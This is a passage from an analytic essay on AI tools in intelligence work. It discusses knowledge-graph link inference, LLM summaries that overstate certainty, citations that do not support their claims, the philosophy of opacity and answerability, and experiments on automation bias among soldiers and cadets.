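The driver mentioned Tolin and Velin Transport in the same sentence but did not say they were connected. Many older tools would have linked them anyway. According to Addepalli and colleagues, tools such as Jigsaw, NetLens and an early version of Palantir connected entities that appeared in the same sentence or document, without specifying the relation. That rule produces six links from the driver's sentence, one for every pair among Tolin, the brigade, Harsk and Velin Transport, and 190 links from a document with 20 names.

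Such co-occurrence is a reasonable clue when two people repeatedly appear in the same reports, but a single shared document is much weaker evidence. All 50 news texts in the deepCOM experiment contained the terms "Syria" and "poison gas", yet about a third had nothing to do with the gas attack the soldiers were studying, and another third, including some stock market news, mentioned it only in passing. SPIDER's developers wanted each link to show the relation given in the text, such as "spoke to", which at least lets the analyst see when the text gives none.

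Newer tools use language models to propose relations, and these inferred links can make up a large share of a graph. In SANS Internet Storm Center's *AI-Powered Knowledge Graph Generator & APTs*, the security specialist Russ McRee ran a free graph-building program on a laptop with Gemma 3, a small Google model, and gave it a news article about a Russian hacking group. The resulting graph had 38 entities and 105 links, of which the program had extracted 52 from the text and inferred 53. With a longer US government advisory and a larger version of Gemma, it inferred 334 of 486 links, or 69 per cent.

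McRee was pleased with both graphs, which seemed to capture the main points of the texts. He did not report checking the inferred links one by one, so it is unclear how many were wrong. The program adds these links to join parts of the graph that would otherwise be disconnected, and many may be harmless or even obvious. But about half the links in the first graph were not stated in the article. The program counts stated and inferred links separately, so a designer could label every link as one or the other.

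In the Tolin example, the software might infer that Marek Tolin works with Velin Transport because both were at Harsk on 3 March. Since the graph already connects the company with the brigade through the Harsk depot, the software might then infer that Tolin helps supply the brigade. Both inferences depend on the false merge, and the second also depends on the first. If the database stores them in the same form as reported links, the software can base later inferences on them as though a source had reported them.

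### A search that always finds something

An analyst now asks, "How does Marek Tolin supply the 14th Brigade?" A typical AI search converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some passage is always closest, even if none contains an answer. The driver's sentence would score well because it contains the right names. The analyst then gets an explanation of something no source reported, unless the developers set a minimum score or the language model that writes the answer detects that the evidence is missing.

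Adding a knowledge graph does not necessarily help. *MemGraphRAG* compared graph-based search with ordinary passage search on medical questions. The graph systems found more of the relevant material, but also so much irrelevant material that their answers were worse. *LinearRAG* (2025) traced similar failures to false triples and to links that contradicted each other because the software had extracted them from separate passages without reconciling them.

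To address this, *LinearRAG* connects each entity directly to the sentences that mention it instead of extracting relations. A search for Tolin would then return the driver's whole sentence, including "possibly". However, that sentence would still connect Tolin to Velin Transport, and the next person or AI tool to read it would have to notice that it states no relation between them.

### The deepCOM experiment

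Nitzl and colleagues, from the Bundeswehr University Munich and the company Aleph Alpha, tested what such tools do for soldiers under time pressure. They published the results in 2024 and used a language model that is now old, but few other experiments have given soldiers a realistic analysis task.

Thirty soldiers took part, and the researchers excluded one for technical reasons. Fourteen of the other 29 used deepCOM with its AI functions: a search that answered questions, one-sentence summaries of paragraphs, and automatic labels for people, places, organisations and times. The remaining 15 used the same interface with a keyword search and saw the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

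The material was 50 news texts about the poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria on 4 April 2017, or at least published around that time. The attack killed at least 86 people. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said that the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that its conventional bombs had hit a rebel gas store or factory. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer 21 questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and then judge the likelihood of 19 statements and their confidence in each judgement. Seven experienced analysts, who had no AI and no time limit, provided the standard for comparison and took almost four hours on average.

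The soldiers with AI averaged 18.2 points on the questions, compared with 11.5 for those without it. The advantage was clearest for short factual answers, such as who controlled the area or how many people had been injured. The groups' scores did not differ significantly on questions that needed longer, more argumentative answers, including how each side explained the release of the gas. The soldiers with AI also gave likelihood estimates closer to the experts', with an average distance of 0.85 on the researchers' measure, compared with 1.04 for the other group.

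The soldiers' confidence did not improve along with their results. Both groups were less confident than the experts. Nitzl and colleagues suggest this may be because the soldiers knew they had not had time to read everything.

Two of the questions were tricks. One asked which other nations took part in the US air strike that followed the attack, and the answer was "none". The other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without poison gas, and a correct answer was "nothing". The AI search got both wrong because it always found a passage that looked like an answer.

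These wrong answers may not have done much damage, because the soldiers with AI did better than the others on every question except one. If the paper numbers its questions in order, that question was about Germany's reaction to the air strike, not one of the tricks. But both groups did poorly on the questions about evidence for the gas, so the AI group's lead there is not impressive.

The soldiers rated the summaries most useful, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the search and 3.1 for the labels. But a summary can leave out relevant details. In the paper's example, the original sentence described an air strike on a small town under rebel control. The summary kept the strike and the town's name but left out the rebels, although one of the 21 questions was about who controlled the area. With other settings, the model also added too much general knowledge from its training, which an analyst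 could mistake for something in the sources.

The experiment gives decent evidence that AI search and summaries help people find facts quickly. It can't show which function helped, because the soldiers had all of them at once. It also measures agreement with seven experts rather than truth. It covers only one scenario with 50 texts, few enough to search by keyword.

### How "possibly" becomes "is"

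The final step is to write the summary. The sentence about Marek Tolin omits "possibly" and "according to one driver", and changes a single meeting on 3 March to "works with". Researchers have measured each of these kinds of change, though mostly using scientific and medical texts.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models single sentences to rewrite and had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain. The table gives the results for the largest models they tested from three companies, as percentages of all sentences.

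| Model | Science rewritten as news: more certain | Less certain | Radiology findings paraphrased: more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 31 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

The radiology results are probably a better guide to intelligence work than the news results, because a radiologist's careful wording is closer to an analyst's, while news style encourages bold statements. All three models made about one in six radiology findings sound more certain. These figures are imprecise because people disagree a lot about how certain a sentence sounds, but the judging model matched the average human view better than a typical individual did.

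Repeated rewriting can make claims sound increasingly certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences on the first paraphrase and 40 per cent by the fifth. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. An intelligence report could easily go through several rewrites if one program turns it into a note, another adds the note to a summary, and a third shortens the summary for a briefing.

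*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) examined summaries of whole medical documents by three smaller or older models. The summaries retained only about half of the findings the researchers tracked. Of the findings that remained, 43 to 46 per cent kept their original level of certainty, while around 40 per cent became definite statements. About a third of the tracked findings were firm negatives such as "no evidence of" a disease, so these figures do not measure lost hedges alone. One of the models lost hedges when summarising even though it classified the certainty of a phrase correctly 78 per cent of the time when asked to.

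A summary can also keep a claim's hedge but make the claim too broad. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It checked whether the summaries had turned statements about particular patients into statements about patients in general, put past results into the present tense, or turned findings into recommendations. Depending on the instructions, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a comparison using medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

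A change of tense is often trivial in a science summary, but in intelligence it can turn an event into a continuing state. "Tolin met an officer in March" describes one meeting, whereas "Tolin meets officers of the brigade" is a claim about his habits that needs several reports to support it.

Models sometimes drop the source as well. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools for journalists, found that a concern quoted from someone in an article could reappear as the model's own statement. The tools rarely invented facts or numbers, so a reader checking for fabrications would find little wrong, even where the model had presented a person's opinion as fact.

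Specific instructions can help, but an analyst can't rely on them to preserve every expression of uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised summary. When Du and colleagues told models to keep uncertain statements uncertain and to add nothing, the share of retained findings that became definite fell from around 40 per cent to between 24 and 29 per cent. When Belem and colleagues explicitly told models to preserve certainty, the models no longer inflated it more often than they reduced it, but about 40 per cent of the rewritten scientific sentences still became more or less certain.

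### Citations that do not support the sentence

The summary about Marek Tolin might cite the driver's report. The citation links to the correct report, which mentions Tolin, Velin Transport and the 14th Brigade in one sentence. An analyst in a hurry might stop checking there, even though the report does not support the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found this pattern in research reports that 14 models wrote from web searches. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the cited links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims attached to them. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool use from 2 steps to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

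These figures may be too harsh. The researchers' software assigned a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The model that checked the claims also counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another test in which 78 to 94 per cent of citations supported their claims, and a harder one in which the best system's citation quality was only 65 per cent. No single error rate applies to every tool, but even at 94 per cent, about six citations in a report with 100 would not support their claims.

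*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where such errors begin in three research systems, in which several AI agents search, take notes and pass material to a main agent that writes the report. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes, meaning unsupported statements or missing or incomplete citations, in about 1 to 15 per cent of the sampled sentences. In one system, AI-Q, the component that summarised all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62 per cent, and the agent that wrote notes from those summaries did so in 71 per cent. In AI-Q's finished reports, 85 per cent of the errors came from the main agent, and most of those were citation errors. The checking method matched human verdicts only about three-quarters of the time, but that can't explain so large a gap between handling one document and combining many.

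An intelligence summary has to combine many reports. Hirsch and colleagues improved their systems slightly by passing on original extracts instead of an agent's notes and telling the main agent to avoid unsourced material. The share of claims fully supported by their citations rose by 5 percentage points.

An older test supports this. In *Where did you get that?*, B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) asked analysts to check GPT-3.5 summaries from a 2023 project. Summary sentences were easier to trace to their sources when software first picked out the most important original sentences and the model only rewrote those. With this method, analysts found full support for at least 74 per cent of the sentences in summaries of news and cyber reports, but only 59 per cent for a messier mixture of social media posts and news about disasters.

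Sometimes a conclusion is right but its explanation omits the evidence that decided it. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) audited 21 findings about company shares from a knowledge graph. The explanations for two of them left out the trading volumes on which the findings depended, although the graph contained those volumes. An analyst with only the explanation could not have confirmed either finding.

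### Which failures newer models have reduced

Strong models now seldom invent things when they summarise or answer questions about a single document. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything. The smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven such errors, some of which affected its judgement of how strong the evidence was. But the larger models left out more than the smaller ones. For an analyst, an omission can be just as serious if the missing detail is that the driver was unsure.

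Progress in reducing overstated certainty has been uneven. In Belem and colleagues' news task, the largest Claude model changed the certainty of 56 per cent of sentences, compared with 75 per cent for the smallest. The largest GPT model did no better than the smallest, and larger models were not consistently better on radiology findings. Peters and Chin-Yee found that several newer models overgeneralised more than older ones, while Claude models of both generations stayed close to the original texts. The choice of model may therefore matter more than its age.

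Citations have not steadily improved either. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, 48 per cent of GPT-5.4's cited claims were supported, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for Opus 4.5. Models released since the summer of 2026 may do better, but none of these studies includes them.

Combining uncertain reports into one judgement is still the hardest part. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI for investigators, found no study in which a language model fully met the standard for verified intelligence. That standard requires a traceable source for every claim, well-judged confidence and clear disclosure of disagreements between sources. In one evaluation the review covers, models wrote usable drafts when sorting and searching reports, but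 none produced an acceptable report when asked to identify which of several similar hacking groups was behind an attack.

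## What it means for a tool to be opaque, and whether that matters

Analysts could catch many of these errors if they could see the reports behind a summary and what the software did with them. A tool is opaque to a user who cannot find out what its output is based on or how the tool produced it. The same tool may be opaque to an analyst but fairly open to the engineer who maintains it, which is why Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system.

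Müller discusses two definitions of opacity. Under Humphreys's, a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on what they are entitled to believe. That would make almost any modern device opaque to almost everyone. Under Durán and Formanek's, a process is opaque to anyone who can't access and survey every step of its justification. Their definition suits intelligence work better, because analysts have to justify their judgements but rarely have to describe a computation. Müller adds that people ask each other for some justification, and for more when the stakes are high, but not for full transparency.

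### Four kinds of opacity

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and nature of machine learning. Burrell was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. An intelligence analyst also depends on source reports, so it helps to separate what is hidden in the model from what is hidden in the sources.

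Suppose a tool outputs the claim that Marek Tolin's company supplied a missile part that reached the 14th Brigade. The claim depends on the four links from the earlier example: Tolin directs Ostra Components, the company shipped the part, the part fits a guidance unit, and the guidance unit went to the brigade.

The model's inner workings may be unreadable. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that people could understand in principle, but that have too many connections to go through, from systems that nobody is in a position to understand. They think large machine-learning systems are usually both. This opacity matters little if a language model took "Ostra Components shipped the part" from a customs record, because the analyst can read the record. It matters much more if the only support for "fits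 a guidance unit" is an image model's comparison of a photograph of the part with photographs of known units, because the analyst has no report to read instead.

The sources may exist but not appear on the screen, so the analyst can't see that the record of Tolin's directorship is three years old. Müller uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases in which whoever runs a system could find the reasons for an output but the person who receives it can't, such as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". A designer can often fix this by adding a button that opens the report. If the software never stored the provenance, though, nobody can recover it from the graph.

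The sources may also be secret. The brigade link may come from an intercepted call that the analyst isn't cleared to read, or from a company that sells shipping data and won't disclose how it matches names. Someone else can inspect the evidence, but the analyst has to take that person's word for it. A colleague with clearance could at least say whether two links share a source, without naming the source.

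Finally, the tool may show every source, but the analyst may not have time to read them all. If 400 documents support the four links and each takes three minutes, reading them takes 20 hours. An analyst with two hours can read 40. If the tool sorts the documents by link, the analyst can choose all 40 from those on the brigade link, which is the weakest. If the tool lists all 400 under the conclusion without sorting them, the analyst is not much better off than with no sources.

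### Opacity, error and uncertainty

Whether a tool is opaque is a separate question from whether it is right. All four links may be true even if the analyst never sees the reports, and a completely open tool can still be wrong, for instance if an adversary forged the customs record and the analyst reads it and believes it.

Uncertainty is also different from opacity. The Tolin chain had a probability of about 0.30, and an analyst who has read every report behind it may still put it at 0.30. Openness doesn't make the evidence stronger, but it lets the analyst see where the evidence is weak.

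Explanations of a model have a similar limit. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that an explanation can correctly report what a model relies on without establishing that the model's outputs match the world, which requires comparing them with the world. For example, software might accurately report that it merged "M. Tolin" with the director because the surname and initial matched. The merge could still be wrong, although the explanation would give an analyst good reason to doubt it.

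### The argument from answerability

The main argument against resting judgements on opaque tools has three premises:

1. The analyst answers for the judgement.
2. Nobody can answer for a judgement whose support they cannot inspect.
3. An opaque tool prevents inspection.

The analyst should therefore not base the judgement on an opaque tool. This conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that being able to answer for a judgement matters more than what the tool would have contributed.

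Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) develop a careful version of this argument in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, a hiring system ranks a Black woman last, possibly because of her race and gender, and a manager has to decide whether to follow the ranking. They rely on the common condition that people are directly morally responsible for an action only if they know, or could know, what they are doing and what will probably follow. A manager who can't find out why the system ranked the woman last may not meet this condition. They conclude that an explanation is often the best way to make sure somebody can be responsible, but they allow exceptions, such as some decisions under extreme time pressure.

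#### Could the institution answer instead?

Baum and colleagues doubt that holding the agency responsible for a report works in general, even though the agency buys the tool, trains the analyst, reviews the draft and issues the report in its own name. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, and even a well-tested system can produce a bad output that none of them could have foreseen.

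Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that having too many responsible people is a more common problem than having too few. On this view, several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. The agency's responsibility would then not reduce the analyst's.

Whoever is right about that, an agency can explain why it believed the part reached the brigade only if someone in the agency looked at the evidence. When sources are secret, it's sensible to assign this to a reviewer with the right clearance, but someone still has to do it. In the Curveball case, US agencies didn't examine the evidence properly until after the invasion.

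#### Must people inspect what they rely on?

Analysts use satellite images without understanding how the camera works, and they accept a missile engineer's opinion without access to the engineer's mind. If they can answer for judgements based on such sources, the second premise is false as stated.

Kiener gives another reason to reject it. In Kiener's sense, people are answerable when others can reasonably ask them for the reasons behind their conduct. A lorry driver who kills a child in an unforeseeable accident is answerable to the parents, even though the driver was not at fault. A short, honest answer may be enough, without a detailed account of what happened.

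However, a commander needs more from an analyst than the parents can demand of the driver, because the commander asks before acting and wants reasons to weigh against other evidence. Knowing that a tool is usually right gives the commander some reason to trust it, but helps little when another report contradicts it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes this difficulty in medicine. A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can question the colleague's reasoning, but can't do the same with a diagnostic model. Analysts can now ask a language model why it gave an answer, but its reply may not describe what actually produced that answer.

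The comparison with cameras also shows that testing can stand in for inspection. Engineers test cameras on objects whose size and position they already know. A more defensible premise would be that people can answer for a judgement if they can inspect what supports it or have good evidence that its source is reliable on that kind of question.

#### Open sources behind a closed model

The third premise is too broad, because an analyst can often inspect the support for a statement without understanding the model that wrote it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) separates the problem that users may not understand a model's logic as a whole from the problem that they may not understand the reasons for one particular output. Reading the customs record shows whether the software's link has support, which is what the analyst has to answer for, even though it solves neither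 problem.

Reading the cited sources checks only what the tool displays. If the search missed a report of the guidance unit burning in a warehouse before delivery, the cited sources won't reveal it. An inferred link has no report to open, although the analyst can check the facts behind it, such as a shared address. The premise therefore holds fully when sources are missing from the screen or the analyst isn't allowed to see them. It holds less often when the model is unreadable but the analyst can open its sources.

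#### The cost of refusing

Refusing a tool can also lead to bad judgements. In the deepCOM experiment, soldiers with AI search and summaries did much better on short factual questions than those without. An analyst who refuses such a tool on principle may miss reports that a commander needs.

Wood and Rebera argue that, all else being equal, the default should be not to deploy an opaque system, and that people should use a predictable program or do the work themselves unless the opaque system clearly helps. But they also treat human judgement as a limited resource. In their example, a commander watching an enemy mobilise can cope for now but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. The commander has no spare staff and no simpler software that would help enough. Handing part of the analysis of surveillance data to an opaque system may then be the responsible choice. They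 argue that doing so redistributes responsibility but never removes it.

Wood and Rebera's test for whether somebody delegated too early fits analysts less well. They say that a person who has handed over tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left. But they also warn that people in that state overlook information, and an analyst who followed their advice would be in it when checking the day's last outputs.

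An analyst can use an opaque tool to find a possible link between Tolin and the brigade, then look for reports that establish it, and base the judgement on those reports. This is less drastic than refusing to use the tool, keeps much of its benefit, and adds only the time needed to check. This approach fails when no report exists or there is no time to find one, so the hard cases are mostly urgent questions and inferred links.

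### Wood's case for familiarity over explanation

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that armed forces expect too much from explanations, which mainly help the engineers who design a system or work out why it failed. Explanations do much less for the people who use the system in combat. In Wood's view, these users need long practice with one system so that they can predict when it will go wrong. Wood compares them to dog handlers, who can't read a dog's mind but usually know when it is about to misbehave.

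Wood argues that explanations can even do harm. One image classifier produced heat maps showing which areas of a photograph counted as evidence for a label, and the maps for "husky" and "flute" were almost the same. Fuller explanations take time that soldiers don't have. Commanders may also treat "explainable" as a box to tick and then neglect training. Wood thinks teamwork matters more, and gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Wood blames poor teamwork between the crew, their equipment and other units, not opacity.

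Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, states more bluntly that trust does not require transparency. If a system works as intended across a huge variety of tests, people can reasonably consider it capable and reliable without knowing how it works. The paper also qualifies the 2024 comparison with dogs, in which Wood expected a handler to predict a dog's behavior far better than an animal psychologist could. Wood now concedes in a footnote that familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions and that some technical knowledge is necessary.

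Both papers are mainly about weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one military AI system do not always apply to another, and the same caution should apply to defences of these systems. A handler sees when the dog attacks the wrong person, and learns from it. An analyst who accepts that a guidance unit went to the 14th Brigade may never find out whether it did, so years of using the tool may make analysts confident in it without teaching them to predict its mistakes. Analysts also often have hours rather than seconds to reach a judgement, but Wood's warning about misleading explanations still applies to them, because a plausible explanation for a bad link could be worse than no explanation.

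### Can a track record replace inspection?

Computational reliabilism is the philosophical theory behind trusting a track record. In the version that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes, researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process yields trustworthy results most of the time. *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts this with the view that people need to know how an algorithm produced its output. It gives the example of a knowledge graph that picked out the drug baricitinib. On that view, access to how the graph works is supposed to justify believing the result.

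In intelligence work, a tool's track record is hard to establish because many claims about an adversary are never definitively confirmed or refuted. With few settled cases, a good record is weak evidence that a tool is accurate. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 of 20 cases right, which would make it look at least 90 per cent accurate. Over 100 cases, its chance of getting 90 or more right is below one in 100, but an agency may wait years for that many cases to be settled.

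The settled cases are also likely to be the easy ones. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 links, and analysts eventually learn the truth about 200 of them, mostly directorships and addresses that appear in public registers. The tool is right about 190 of these, so its record is 95 per cent. If it is right about only 560 of the other 800, its true success rate is 75 per cent, but nobody would know because analysts never learn which of those 800 links are correct.

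Hatherley raises the related difficulty that a tool's reliability depends on which group of cases one counts. A tool might do well on links in general but badly on links between people and companies in one country, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one success rate to the other. A tool's past record also becomes less relevant when conditions change, as when an adversary starts shipping parts through new companies. Developers respond by updating the model, after which the same inputs may produce a different answer, and users may not understand why. Hatherley cites research in which people and a system performed worse together after an update, until the people had relearned how the system behaved. If the Pentagon replaces the language model behind Maven's text tools, experience with the old model may be a poor guide to the new one.

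Agencies can build a sound track record for a tool on steps whose answers they can check. They can compare a translation with the original, or an extracted link with the report it came from, and repeat this thousands of times. They can also test the tool on old cases or exercises with known answers, although current cases may differ. For these steps, a track record can reasonably replace inspection of every output. It can't replace inspection of the conclusion that Tolin's part reached the brigade, because accurate extraction doesn't show that the reports were true or that the links belong together.

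### Ninety per cent without sources or eighty with them

Suppose two tools answer the same 100 questions. The closed tool gets 90 right and shows no sources. The sourced tool gets 80 right and shows the source of every link. An analyst who accepts every answer should choose the closed tool, because it makes 10 errors instead of 20.

If the analyst can correct any error they notice, checking must lead them to correct more than 10 of the sourced tool's 20 errors, without overturning any of its right answers, for them to come out ahead. An analyst who wrongly overturns 4 of the 80 right answers must correct more than 14 errors, and one who overturns 10 must correct all 20 just to draw level.

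Often the analyst can reject a bad answer but has nothing to put in its place. Suppose they reject 12 of the 20 errors and no right answers. That leaves 80 right answers and 8 wrong ones, compared with 90 and 10 from the closed tool. The analyst avoids 2 errors but loses 10 right answers, which is worthwhile only if one wrong answer does more harm than five right ones do good. That may well be the case before an air strike but not in a routine search for leads.

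Limited time and bad sources both make the target harder to reach. An analyst who can check only half the answers, chosen at random, will find about 10 of the 20 errors even with perfect checking, which is enough to tie but not to do better. To do better, they need some way to pick out the doubtful answers. If 6 of the 20 errors come from forged or lying sources that look sound, reading the sources can expose at most 14, and the analyst must correct more than 10 of those.

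Sources also help the analyst combine a tool's answer with other evidence, an advantage that a count of right answers leaves out. For example, an analyst may hold a separate report that is four times as likely to exist if the tool's answer is true as if it is false. If the report is independent of the closed tool's answer, it raises the probability from 90 to 97 per cent. But if the tool has already used the report, the probability stays at 90, and the analyst can't tell which is the case. With the sourced tool, the analyst can see that the report is new and raise the probability from 80 to 94 per cent.

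## When analysts trust AI output too much or too little

Showing an analyst the source of every link helps only if the analyst then rejects the wrong answers and keeps the right ones. People fail at this in two ways. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have made them doubt it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that the machine is reliable. Calibrated reliance means relying on the tool where it is right and not where it is wrong.

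### Why more trust is not the aim

| | Analyst accepts the answer | Analyst rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Correct use | Lost finding, possibly from algorithm aversion |
| Tool is wrong | Error, possibly from automation bias | Correct rejection |

The table includes the word "possibly" because one outcome can't show that an analyst was biased. If an adversary forged the customs record behind a link, and no available evidence contradicted it, the analyst who accepted the link was unlucky rather than biased.

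Automation bias can also cause mistakes when the tool gives no warning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software for security flaws, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. An analyst makes an error of omission by assuming there is only one M. Tolin because the software did not warn of a second.

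*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper on military AI, describes calibration as a match between a user's trust and what the technology can do. A match on average is not enough, because analysts also need to tell which outputs are right. Suppose a tool suggests 100 links, 80 of which are right, and two analysts each accept 80, matching the tool's accuracy. The first picks links at random, so she accepts about 16 wrong ones and rejects about 16 right ones, for about 32 mistakes. The second reads the reports, accepts 4 wrong links and rejects 4 right ones, for 8 mistakes. A third analyst who accepts all 100 links trusts the tool too much but makes only 20 mistakes, fewer than the first.

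### From the general public to West Point

The largest experiment on this subject in a military setting used members of the public. In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with some features hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

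In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, then received advice and could change it. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. These variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth the participants got no advice.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not necessarily an error, and the people who switched least may also have ignored more good advice. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence.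 When their switches changed whether the answer was right, about half were improvements among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

In May 2025, researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

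| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The third row is the more useful version of this result, because it covers only the rounds in which the advice was wrong and is adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The second row seems to also include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could have followed wrong advice.

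The last row probably doesn't show that both groups reject sound advice almost half the time, though it appears to. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. Yet they analysed 516 cadet rounds, and the 236 cadets would have had only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that nearly all of those rounds were included. If the advice was right in half of the 516, the 229 "rejections" make up almost 90 per cent of the rounds with right advice. Given their practice scores, the cadets can't have started with the wrong answer that often. Since the researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched, many of the "rejections" probably came from cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The experiment therefore offers little support for the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common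 than automation bias.

It's also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped, and the cadets did know more about AI. However, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for people's group. The public's practice scores were barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after adjusting for those scores. The groups also differed in motivation and in when they took part, and only 45 per cent of the cadets contacted completed the survey.

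The cadets paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but here the description was worthless because the advice was right or wrong at random either way. An exaggerated account of a tool's testing could easily mislead an officer with the same habit.

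For working analysts, the study is mainly evidence that rates of automation bias differ between groups, so the public's rate may not apply to them. It is weak evidence of what their own rate would be, because their work differs from the cadets' task. The cadets judged one picture in seconds and could see the features that settled the answer. An analyst who reads that Marek Tolin supplies the 14th Brigade has to find and weigh several reports to check the claim. The cadets also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an analyst often sees the AI's summary first.

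No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether intelligence analysts or officers follow a language model's mistakes. The 2024 deepCOM experiment is closer to their work, but its two trick questions were too few to measure automation bias.

### How intelligence professionals gain and lose trust

Interviews give a better picture of real intelligence work, though they can't show how often something happens. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique. They asked people with experience in naval intelligence to describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool, then coded the accounts for factors that might explain the change. The first nine accounts included four gains in trust and five losses. Whether people could understand the tool came up in eight of the nine, and its usefulness in six.

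In half of the stories about gaining trust, people mentioned the tool's reputation among colleagues. One person trusted a tool a little before using it, because "the team was already using the tool and I trusted the team".

The researchers later had accounts of 30 incidents from 29 intelligence professionals, including collectors and analysts from various US military and intelligence organisations. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) found 27 cases in these accounts where other people's dealings with a tool had changed the participant's own trust. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the tool, and seven concerned how well other people had labelled or entered the data. One participant lost trust because analysts labelling the training data could not record their confidence or answer "I don't know".

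Seven more cases arose while people were using a tool. In four of them, people outside the tool confirmed or disputed its output. In two, participants lost trust because colleagues could no longer spot the tool's errors, and in one, a technician across the hallway could fix problems quickly. The last three cases arose afterward, and included colleagues' use of outputs that were verifiably wrong. One participant's team needed a month or longer to work out an answer properly, and then had to correct people who had "already latched on to the AI output".

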